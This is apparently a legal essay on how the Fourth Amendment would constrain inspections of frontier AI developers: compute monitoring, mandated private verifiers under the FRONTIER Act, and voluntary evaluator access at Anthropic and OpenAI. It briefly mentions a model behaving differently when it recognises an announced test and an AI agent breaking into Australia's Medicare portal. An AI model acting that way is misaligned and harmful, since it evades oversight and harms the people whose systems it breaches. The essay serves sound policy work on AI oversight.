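The closest decided case to compute monitoring is about lobster fishing. In March 2022 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which fifteen states and the District of Columbia jointly manage coastal fishing, told its members to require location trackers on the boats of lobstermen who hold federal permits. Maine adopted its rule in September 2023. According to *Brief in Opposition*, by the state's lawyers Frey, Wright and Dafoe, the device records a boat's position once a minute when the boat is moving (1,440 times over a full day) and once every six hours when it is moored or docked (four times a day). The rule applies whenever the boat is in the water, so the tracker also records the owner's personal trips.

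The commission wanted detailed maps of where the fleet works to help scientists estimate the lobster stock and help federal regulators protect right whales, which get entangled in fishing lines. The maps would also record the fishery's footprint for talks about offshore energy and help officers find gear to inspect in a very large area of sea. The commission chose a one-minute interval because it judged this necessary to tell a boat that is fishing from one that is travelling.

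Five lobstermen sued in January 2024. The trial judge dismissed the case but encouraged them to seek an authoritative ruling, and one of them, Frank Thompson, appealed. On 18 November 2025 the First Circuit, which covers Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, ruled for the state in *Thompson v. Wilson*. Judge Thompson (2025), who happens to share the lobsterman's surname, wrote the opinion.

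Concessions by both sides shaped the outcome. Maine accepted that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their trade was closely regulated. Frank Thompson tried to withdraw the lobstermen's concession on appeal, but the First Circuit held him to it. The court therefore did not decide whether lobster fishing is closely regulated, and it expressly left open whether *Patel* had changed the standard for closely regulated industries. An AI developer would dispute that its industry is closely regulated.

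The lobsterman first argued that round-the-clock tracking was so intrusive that no exception could justify it. The judge replied that the Burger test alone determines whether a search of a closely regulated business is reasonable. The test already accounts for the owner's reduced privacy, so a court does not weigh privacy again.

He then argued that the tracking failed the second *Burger* condition, necessity, because Maine could have tracked boats only when they were fishing for lobster in federal waters, or collected positions less often. He read *Patel* as requiring the least intrusive method, relying on Justice Scalia's claim in dissent that the majority had imposed that rule. Judge Thompson answered that the condition requires that warrantless searches be necessary, not that the state choose the least intrusive kind, and that both of his alternatives would still have been warrantless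 searches. "Our Fourth Amendment precedent has not concerned itself with the necessity of ping rates," she wrote. The method need only reasonably serve the state's interest, and Maine had explained that letting owners switch trackers on and off might distort the data.

That is a fair reading of *Patel*, where the justices considered whether police could use ex parte warrants, not whether they could have requested the registers by email. But on that reading, the second condition barely limits how far a search goes. A rule requiring cameras on deck would pass as easily as one requiring a location tracker. The court also spent little time on why Maine could not get warrants, because the lobsterman had not argued that it could. It relied mainly on older decisions that treat searches at sea as special.

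On the third condition, the judge conceded that a constant search strains the time limits that courts usually look for. She was persuaded because the device tracks every covered boat in the same way, leaving no room for discretion, and reports only time and position. She also thought a business-hours limit would make no sense for people who may haul traps at almost any hour, or for trucks that run all night. The lobstermen had alleged that the device could pick up sound on board, but the trial judge had found that their own documents contradicted this.

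The lobsterman also invoked *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of a phone's past locations. In a footnote, the judge declined to apply it because it concerned a criminal investigation. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because officials learn the same things from a minute-by-minute record of a man's movements whichever agency collects it.

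### The Supreme Court's refusal

In March 2026, Frank Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petitioner's Reply Brief*, his lawyers Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues relied on *United States v. Jones* (2012), which held that attaching a tracker to someone's car is a search because police physically intrude on his property. They argued that this protection should also count when a court decides whether a search is reasonable. They claimed that the Sixth and Ninth Circuits confine regulatory searches to the regulated business, whereas the First Circuit had let Maine follow a boat on private trips. They added that nine other Atlantic states were subject to the same mandate and that farms or pharmacies could be next.

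Several organisations supported him. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that *Burger* authorised "warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance". The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* described the ruling as a "replicable framework" that any agency could use to impose tracking with no end date. It also argued that fixing a tracker to a boat is a seizure, which an exception for searches cannot authorise. Cushman, Thorp and colleagues (2026), writing for the American Farm Bureau Federation, asked whether close regulation of lobster fishing lets officials track a boat while it is being used for something else.

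Frey and colleagues replied that the word "trespass" never appeared in the lobsterman's 43-page opening brief to the First Circuit. They argued that *Jones* helps a court decide whether a search happened, which Maine had admitted, but not whether the search was reasonable. They also denied that the appeals courts disagreed. In the main Ninth Circuit case, *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the court struck down unannounced inspections of home day-care centres at any hour. Frey and colleagues said those homes stopped being businesses when the children left, but lobster fishing has no closing time, and officers may board a vessel at sea without suspicion. Garrison and colleagues answered that officers board vessels only occasionally, whereas tracking is constant.

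Maine had the better argument about whether the Court should take this case, given the concessions and the late change of theory. On the merits, the lobsterman made a good point about private trips, because tracking a boat that is not fishing yields no data about the catch. Maine answered that owners would forget or abuse an off switch. That justifies some tracking of private trips but does not make those trips part of the fishing trade.

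The justices were interested enough to ask Maine for a response in June, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news site. On 5 October 2026 they refused to hear the case, but a refusal sets no precedent. At least four of the nine justices must vote to take a case, and they reject most without giving reasons. They may have thought the First Circuit was right, or that it was wrong but this case was a poor one for correcting it. The First Circuit's decision still binds federal trial judges in that circuit, and judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

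### Charter boats and gun shops

The charter-boat operators mentioned in the Tenth Circuit's kennel case had defeated a similar tracking rule in 2023, in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. Their trackers would have reported private trips as well as paid ones. The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down chiefly because Congress had not authorised it in the fishing statute. The court added that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but that remark carries less weight because the operators would have won without it. Unlike the lobstermen, the charter operators had not conceded that they were closely regulated, so the lobster and charter-boat decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest.

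The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 27 August 2026 matters more for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in that circuit. Since January 2024, California has required every licensed gun dealer to record video and sound around the clock at entrances and wherever guns are displayed or sold, and to keep the recordings for a year. Dealers must certify annually that the system works. They may share recordings only in a few circumstances, such as under a warrant or for an insurance claim. An official already inspecting the shop may use the system to check that it complies, but only if the law would not otherwise require a warrant.

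The gun dealers argued that the state searched them from the moment a camera started recording. Koh (2026), writing for two of the three judges in *Richards v. Newsom*, rejected this. The Supreme Court had said in *Carpenter* that the search took place when the government obtained the phone records, and repeated this in 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which was also about phone location data. California had not obtained any recordings. Koh also concluded that the law did not turn dealers into government agents. She cited a 1974 decision in which the Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about banks required to keep certain records, and noted that many gun shops already had cameras.

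She added that the law would pass the Burger test even if it did authorise inspections. It specified who could inspect which businesses, which parts of the premises and which equipment, and for what purpose. It did not confine visits to business hours, but burglars steal guns at night, so shops still need to comply after closing.

Judge Lee dissented in part, though he did not defend the dealers' theory about the moment of recording. He objected that the law let officials enter a dealer's premises at any hour, including the homes some dealers work from, and put no limit on how they checked the equipment. An inspector could listen to hours of customers' conversations on the pretext of making sure the recorder worked. Lee also thought the sound recording violated the First Amendment, because people talk politics in gun shops and would stop if they knew the state might listen.

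Koh answered that access "for the purpose of inspecting the system for compliance" could not mean hours of listening, and that the power to inspect came from other statutes, which the dealers had not challenged. The majority is probably right about what the words mean, but Judge Lee's practical concern remains, because an inspector has to play some of a recording to know whether it is clear, and the statute does not specify how much.

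### What the rulings imply for compute monitoring

A law could require developers to keep detailed compute logs on their own machines without sending them to anyone. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling this would not be a search, so Congress or California could require it whether or not frontier AI is closely regulated. Officials would still need lawful authority to read the logs, such as an ordinary subpoena or a warrant, and the retention rule would bar the company from deleting them in the meantime. This is the safest design for a government unsure whether courts would treat frontier AI as closely regulated.

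The government would face more difficulty if the law required the machines to send readings to an agency as they ran. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned individuals, and a company's expectation of privacy in its chip usage may be weaker. If a court found such an expectation, the search would begin when the agency received the data. Attaching a government meter to the company's hardware would be a search under *Jones* regardless of any expectation of privacy, because it would be a physical intrusion. Either search would need a warrant or have to fall within the closely regulated industry exception.

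If a court accepted that the largest developers are closely regulated, the lobster case would help the government considerably. Data centres run all night, so nobody could sensibly demand that inspections be limited to business hours. An automatic feed would treat every covered company alike. The agency would not have to prove that it chose the least intrusive reporting interval, at least in the First Circuit.

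The scope of the readings would matter most. A feed limited to each chip's identity, job number and level of use would resemble a record of a boat's time and position. A company with 50,000 chips reporting once a minute would send 72 million readings a day, but they would reveal little about the content of the work. They could still show when a large training run was under way, because such a run usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, whereas the load from answering customers rises and falls with demand. A feed that included the code or the training data would be more like a search of the boat. Even the narrow feed would show a rival when a company was training its next model, so the agency would have to keep the readings secret.

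The lobsterman's objection about private trips is weaker for chips. Monitoring his boat while he visits relatives reveals nothing about the lobster stock, but a company would hide an undeclared run on chips that are supposedly idle. The government could therefore justify monitoring all the chips a developer uses, not just those assigned to declared runs.

A developer would have better arguments on other points. The First Circuit did not have to consider seriously whether warrants would work, and they might work for compute. Federal criminal rules already let a judge authorise a tracking device for renewable periods of up to 45 days. A judge could similarly authorise a chip monitor for a longer period, since an agency that watches a company all year does not need surprise after the first day. Although a machine has no discretion, a person still decides which odd readings deserve a visit. And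 after the charter-boat case, an agency with a general power to make AI safety rules should not assume that this power covers chip monitoring, which Congress would need to authorise expressly.

### Cloud companies

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer may keep the computers of hospitals, banks and shops in the same building. Even if the developer were closely regulated, the cloud company would not become so merely by renting to it. Garrison and colleagues quote a Sixth Circuit decision about parked cars, which held that the exception "applies to industries, not objects". Training a model on a chip does not make the chip part of frontier AI development when it is later used to process X-rays.

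A statute could try to treat large cloud hosting as closely regulated in its own right, but the case would be weaker than for AI developers because renting out computers is a general business. It would be simpler to require the host to keep records of its largest jobs and to let the agency subpoena them. The developer might be unable to object, because the third-party doctrine would probably cover the host's billing records.

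In 1964 the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. By the same reasoning, a cloud company should not be able to consent to a search of the files a developer stores with it. If those files are encrypted and the company does not hold the key, it also has no practical way to give an inspector access.

### Users and their conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and developers keep many of those conversations. These users are not in the AI business and have no notice of inspections. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) describes a similar problem with companies such as Uber and Airbnb. Inspectors used to check a firm's own goods and books, but regulators who demand data from a technology company obtain detailed information about its customers. Because of the third-party doctrine, only the company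 can object, and it may have little reason to.

Hans illustrates the danger with trip data that New York City's taxi regulator released in 2014 in answer to a freedom-of-information request. The regulator had disguised the numbers that identified each car and driver, but a computer scientist reversed the disguise. A graduate student then matched the data with photographs of celebrities getting into taxis and worked out individual journeys. Conversations with a chatbot would be harder to disguise than taxi trips, because people name themselves, their families and their employers.

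Hans proposes a narrow tailoring test, in which a court would ask whether the government had collected only what its regulatory purpose needed. The First Circuit has since taken the opposite approach, at least for the second Burger condition, by refusing to compare Maine's method with less intrusive ones. Courts could still adopt a tailoring rule for customers' data, since the lobstermen in that case were complaining about their own boats. Hans also suggests that legislators could write privacy rules into the programmes if judges do not change the doctrine.

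Users might have a stronger privacy claim than taxi passengers. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* show that a person can keep a privacy interest in some records that a company holds, and a private conversation is at least as sensitive as a list of places. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for the contents of stored email, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether conversations with a chatbot get the same protection. The customers in the gun-shop case lost, but the state had not listened to anyone, and their First Amendment claim failed because they showed only a fear of misuse.

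An inspector can check most safety duties without reading users' conversations, and the draft statute for AI inspections excludes those conversations from inspection. The hard case is an incident in which a user got help with a weapon, because the conversation is then the main evidence. The agency could seek a warrant in that case, since it would have a specific reason to want a specific file.

### Employees

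Employees have their own Fourth Amendment rights, though fewer at work. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld warrantless drug and alcohol tests of railway workers, partly because their expectations of privacy were "diminished by reason of their participation in an industry that is regulated pervasively". If frontier AI were also treated as a pervasively regulated industry, engineers could expect inspectors to read their technical notes and messages about a safety test.

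Employees' personal phones, bags and homes are different, because the statute regulates the company's models and not its staff. Engineers often work remotely and can start a job on thousands of chips from a laptop at home. In *Rush*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment still protects the rest of the house when someone runs a business from home, and it limited inspections to the rooms and hours that the business used. An inspector could examine an engineer's remote work through the company's logs and has no need to visit the home.

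### If the model had rights of its own

No court has held that a model has Fourth Amendment rights, and the Amendment protects "the people". Imagining such a ruling is still useful because it separates the exception's two justifications, notice and necessity.

The government would have to show that the exception applied to the model itself, even if the developer had a reduced expectation of privacy. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, which is why the hotel clerk could not waive the guest's rights.

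The notice rationale would fail for a model. A model did not choose to be trained and cannot resign, so it never consented in the way *Barlow's* requires. It might come closer to meeting the weaker test in *Dewey*, which requires only awareness of inspections, since its training data could include the statute. But knowing about inspections lowers a person's expectation of privacy because he can act on the knowledge, by choosing other work or keeping his letters at home, and a model can do neither.

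Warrantless inspection would be just as necessary, because rights would not make an undeclared model harder to hide or less dangerous. The need for surprise might even grow, since a model that recognised an announced test could behave differently during it.

The nearest human comparison to a model is a worker who lives on regulated premises. In *Anobile v. Pelligrino* (2002), the Second Circuit accepted that horse racing was closely regulated, but held that the exception did not allow warrantless searches of the dormitory rooms where some workers at a New York racetrack lived. The court protected the privacy of those rooms even though the workers had chosen racing and so had better notice of searches than any model could.

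A model seems to have the stronger claim to privacy, but its private space can't be separated from the rest of it. Officials at a racetrack can search the stables and leave the bedrooms alone, but a model's weights would be the worker, the living quarters and the company's stock all at once. A rule protecting the model's private space would therefore put the whole model out of inspectors' reach. A judge might instead distinguish between activities. Inspectors could test how the model answers customers and staff, much as they could watch a groom at work, but would need a warrant to examine the calculations inside it.

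Because the Burger test begins with a reduced expectation of privacy, necessity alone could not justify the exception, and officials would need a warrant for anything that counted as a search of the model. They could get the warrant ex parte, which would preserve surprise. If the model wanted to challenge the warrant afterwards, the developer could not safely speak for it, since a company might agree to a search that its model had reason to resist.

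## Private auditors and voluntary access

Most of the federal proposals would have private assessors examine AI companies, and some companies have begun giving outsiders access voluntarily. Both arrangements might avoid the Fourth Amendment, which restricts only the government and its agents. But a legislature cannot avoid the Amendment just by having a private firm conduct its searches.

### When a private search counts as the government's

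*United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) began when a forklift damaged a parcel at a Federal Express depot. Employees opened it to check the contents for an insurance claim, found bags of white powder inside a tube, and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to the employees' search, whatever their reasons for it, because they had acted on their own. The federal agent who arrived later could look at what they had already seen, because it was no longer private. A court would have to judge anything he did beyond that separately.

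If an AI company's assessor is truly private, officials could probably read whatever the assessor has read and chooses to pass on. Opening a file that the assessor copied but never looked at would be a new search.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered federal drug and alcohol rules for private railways. One set of rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents. Another allowed, but did not require, railways to test workers in certain circumstances, such as after a speeding violation. The Court held that even the optional tests were government searches. The rules overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements, entitled the federal agency to receive certain results, and barred railways from bargaining away their power to test. Workers who refused a test lost their posts. The Court treated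 these features as signs of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation". It nonetheless upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant.

The Tenth Circuit applied similar reasoning to electronic files in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's automatic filter had matched a picture attached to a man's email to a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit, where an analyst opened it and looked at three other attachments that nobody at AOL had viewed. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch held that the center had acted as part of the government or as its agent, largely because Congress had given it special duties and powers in handling such reports. Courts have generally treated email providers' own scanning as private, because federal law requires them to report abuse they find but does not require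 them to look for it. Under that distinction, a search that an AI law orders an assessor to make is a government search.

### Whether an assessor would be searching for the government

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, combines public and private features. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), but each developer would choose and hire its own. The developer could impose security rules on the IVO's staff if the rules were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential information. The IVO would have to report at least every six months and would use its professional judgment about whether to report more often.

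But the IVO needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce, who must approve its tests and methods in advance and revoke the licence if the IVO departs from them in a way that seriously impairs its work. The developer must give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, personnel, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes this access as available "at any time", but the bill applies those words only to the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments to check earlier findings, see whether a developer has fixed a problem, or follow up a safety incident.

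A developer arguing that this is a government search would first point out that it must hire an IVO and open its files, and that each refusal could cost up to $1 million a day. The railway workers in *Skinner* won on whether the tests were government searches, even for tests that the government had not required. The government would also share in the results, because the IVO must send every report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General may ask for the supporting material. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

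Government lawyers would answer that the developer picks its own examiner, whereas the railway workers and the man whose email the analyst opened had no say. They could also point out that federal securities law makes public companies pay independent accountants to examine their books, and hardly anyone regards those accountants as government agents. In *United States v. Solomon* (1975), the Second Circuit held that the New York Stock Exchange was not acting for the government when it questioned an officer of a member firm, even though the exchange's rules punished officers who refused to answer. That case concerned the right against self-incrimination, but it raised a similar question about whether a private body was acting for the government.

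The stock exchange, however, was investigating for its own purposes, whereas an IVO would be at a developer only for the purpose Congress gave it. I think a court would probably treat an assessment ordered by the Under Secretary as a government search, because an official decides when it happens and what it is for. Routine assessments are a closer case, but a court would probably reach the same result because developers must admit the IVO and its reports go automatically to the federal government.

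The annual audits that the bill requires of developers in the next tier down are easier to defend as private. Any competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer can carry them out without a licence. Officials can ask for the audit report but not for the material behind it. The bill is unclear about redactions, since one clause gives officials only the redacted report and another seems to entitle the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. But refusing the auditor access could cost a developer $1 million a day, so it could still argue that it had no real choice.

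If the IVO's work is private, then under *Jacobsen* officials could see any supporting material the IVO had already examined. If it is governmental, the IVO's initial examination of the company's files must satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

### Contesting a demand while the fines build up

Even if an IVO searches on the government's behalf, Congress might not need the closely regulated industry exception. The default rule in *Patel* requires only precompliance review, and a lawsuit to collect a fine might come early enough to provide it.

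The bill gives a developer no procedure for objecting to an IVO's request. It provides a hearing and a route to court for emergency orders, but only penalties for refusing access. A developer that thought a request excessive could refuse and wait for the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted into enforcement, to sue. The judge would then decide whether the IVO reasonably needed the material. The developer would not have to pay a penalty before that ruling, and nobody could go to jail for refusing, whereas the Los Angeles motel owners risked arrest on the spot.

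Each day of refusal counts as a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. A developer that lost its case after 60 days could owe up to $60 million, and after a year up to $365 million. A judge could impose less. Still, a company that only just qualified as very large, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, would take in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would exceed a fifth of its revenue for as long as the dispute lasted. Many companies in that position would hand over the records instead of going to court over whether they had to.

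In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not set penalties so heavy that a railway would not dare to challenge the law in court. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), it rejected a mining company's similar complaint about daily fines, because the company would owe nothing until after a full review. Government lawyers would rely on *Thunder Basin*, but the fines in that case were only a few thousand dollars a day. Their argument would be stronger against OpenAI, which could afford to litigate, than against a developer near the revenue threshold.

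A developer could also sue first and ask a judge to declare the demand unreasonable. The bill's bar on early lawsuits over emergency orders does not apply to access demands. But the fines would keep growing unless the judge suspended them.

Congress could solve the problem with one sentence suspending the fines while a court considers an objection that the developer has filed promptly and in good faith. Some developers would object just to gain time, so the clause would need a short deadline for rulings and a duty to preserve the disputed files. The delay would do less harm than in a surprise inspection, because an IVO that works with a company all year does not depend on arriving unannounced. The access rules should then survive under *Patel*, whether or not frontier AI is closely regulated. If the fines were not suspended, the government might have to rely on the closely regulated industry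 exception, and the case for applying it to the largest developers is uncertain.

### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access that no law requires. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give a team of outside evaluators desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings and disclose what Anthropic had refused to show them, "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan within hours, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The White House accord, signed later that month, did not explain how such reviews should work.

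The negotiations were harder than the announcements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The talks included proposals to have company staff watch evaluators at work and to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only the usual power to redact confidential information, not approval rights over whole reports.

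Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture was a poor choice for the first evaluator by that standard.

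Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff may publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, described METR as the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier,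 carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

The first large test of these terms came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, not just the categories it announced in October, so METR may have done the work under separate terms. Readers must largely trust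 METR's judgment, though METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

OpenAI had made less progress by October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted the company as saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The Fourth Amendment would not protect them from such a search if OpenAI did it on its own initiative, because OpenAI is a private party.

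OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A routine government inspection limited to three days, as in the draft statute above, might have ended before those transcripts arrived.

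### What consent covers, and who can withdraw it

The Fourth Amendment hardly affects these arrangements, because METR is a private body and Anthropic invited it in. The White House accord gives no official a right to see the results, which weakens any argument under *Skinner* that the accord amounts to official encouragement. Unlike the railway workers in that case, Anthropic has also agreed to the arrangement, and a company's voluntary consent would make a search lawful even if government officials carried it out. A court would look harder at that consent if, for example, an agency had threatened to cancel the contracts of any developer that kept evaluators out.

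Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a search by consent may extend only as far as a reasonable person would have understood the consent to go. Anthropic's invitation to METR therefore would not allow a Commerce Department official to join METR's team without Anthropic's agreement. *Jacobsen* suggests that the Fourth Amendment would not prevent METR from deciding on its own to give officials something it had already read, so Anthropic would have to rely on its contract for protection. Prosecutors might also subpoena METR's notes, and under the third-party doctrine Anthropic could struggle to object. Developers' lawyers thus have a good reason to limit what evaluators may copy and take away.

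A person who consents to a search can usually withdraw consent before the search is finished. A private evaluator's access depends on its contract, and unless Anthropic has agreed to a fixed term, it can presumably end that access at any time. Neither a statute nor the accord would penalise it for doing so. In their open letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliation, but the letter itself cannot provide it.

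Even without an explicit threat, the possibility of losing access can affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. An inspector with a statutory right of entry does not have to consider whether a blunt report will prevent the next visit.

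### Private audit or government review

Critics of the companies want the government to take the lead. Joseph Miller, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that developers "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in" (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Others quoted by CNBC compare the present system to letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance. The amount of work involved in an audit supports the critics' case. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has some interest in saying this, but his point about staffing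 is hard to dispute.

Anthropic has argued that private audits need to be backed by a government decision. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and an agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. He compared models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before anyone can sell them. The accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require each developer to engage at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill that gave the agency less power, since only a federal judge could halt a model.

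A check before release is the easiest kind of government review to defend legally, because it resembles the licensing inspections that the Supreme Court did not question in 1967. But such a check would miss models that a company never sells, such as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Among opponents of government review, President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and does not want to slow the industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. That is a fair worry about expensive compulsory tests, but it applies equally when a private firm runs them.

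The more serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting in which evaluators ran it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Government staff would have to use the same methods and recruit from the same small pool of experts, so this is a reason to expect less from both kinds of review. It favours private firms only if they can hire better people.

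Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verification, supports the FRONTIER Act as a way to get expert review without building a large agency. OpenAI supports the bill's audits but not the whole bill. To keep assessors honest, the bill requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Under Secretary could apparently also order a different IVO to repeat an assessment.

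Those safeguards have gaps. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so losing its licence would be the main penalty for careless work. The bill also does not forbid a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one, although the licensing regulations could. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the underlying problem is money, because someone has to pay the evaluators.

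Congress could charge the developers a fee, have the Under Secretary choose each company's IVO, and pay the IVO from the fees. That would remove most of the conflict of interest, but also the government's best argument that the IVO is a private party, because the developer would no longer choose its own examiner. If Congress wanted auditors independent of the developers, it would have to write the access rules assuming that the Fourth Amendment applies to the auditors' inspections.
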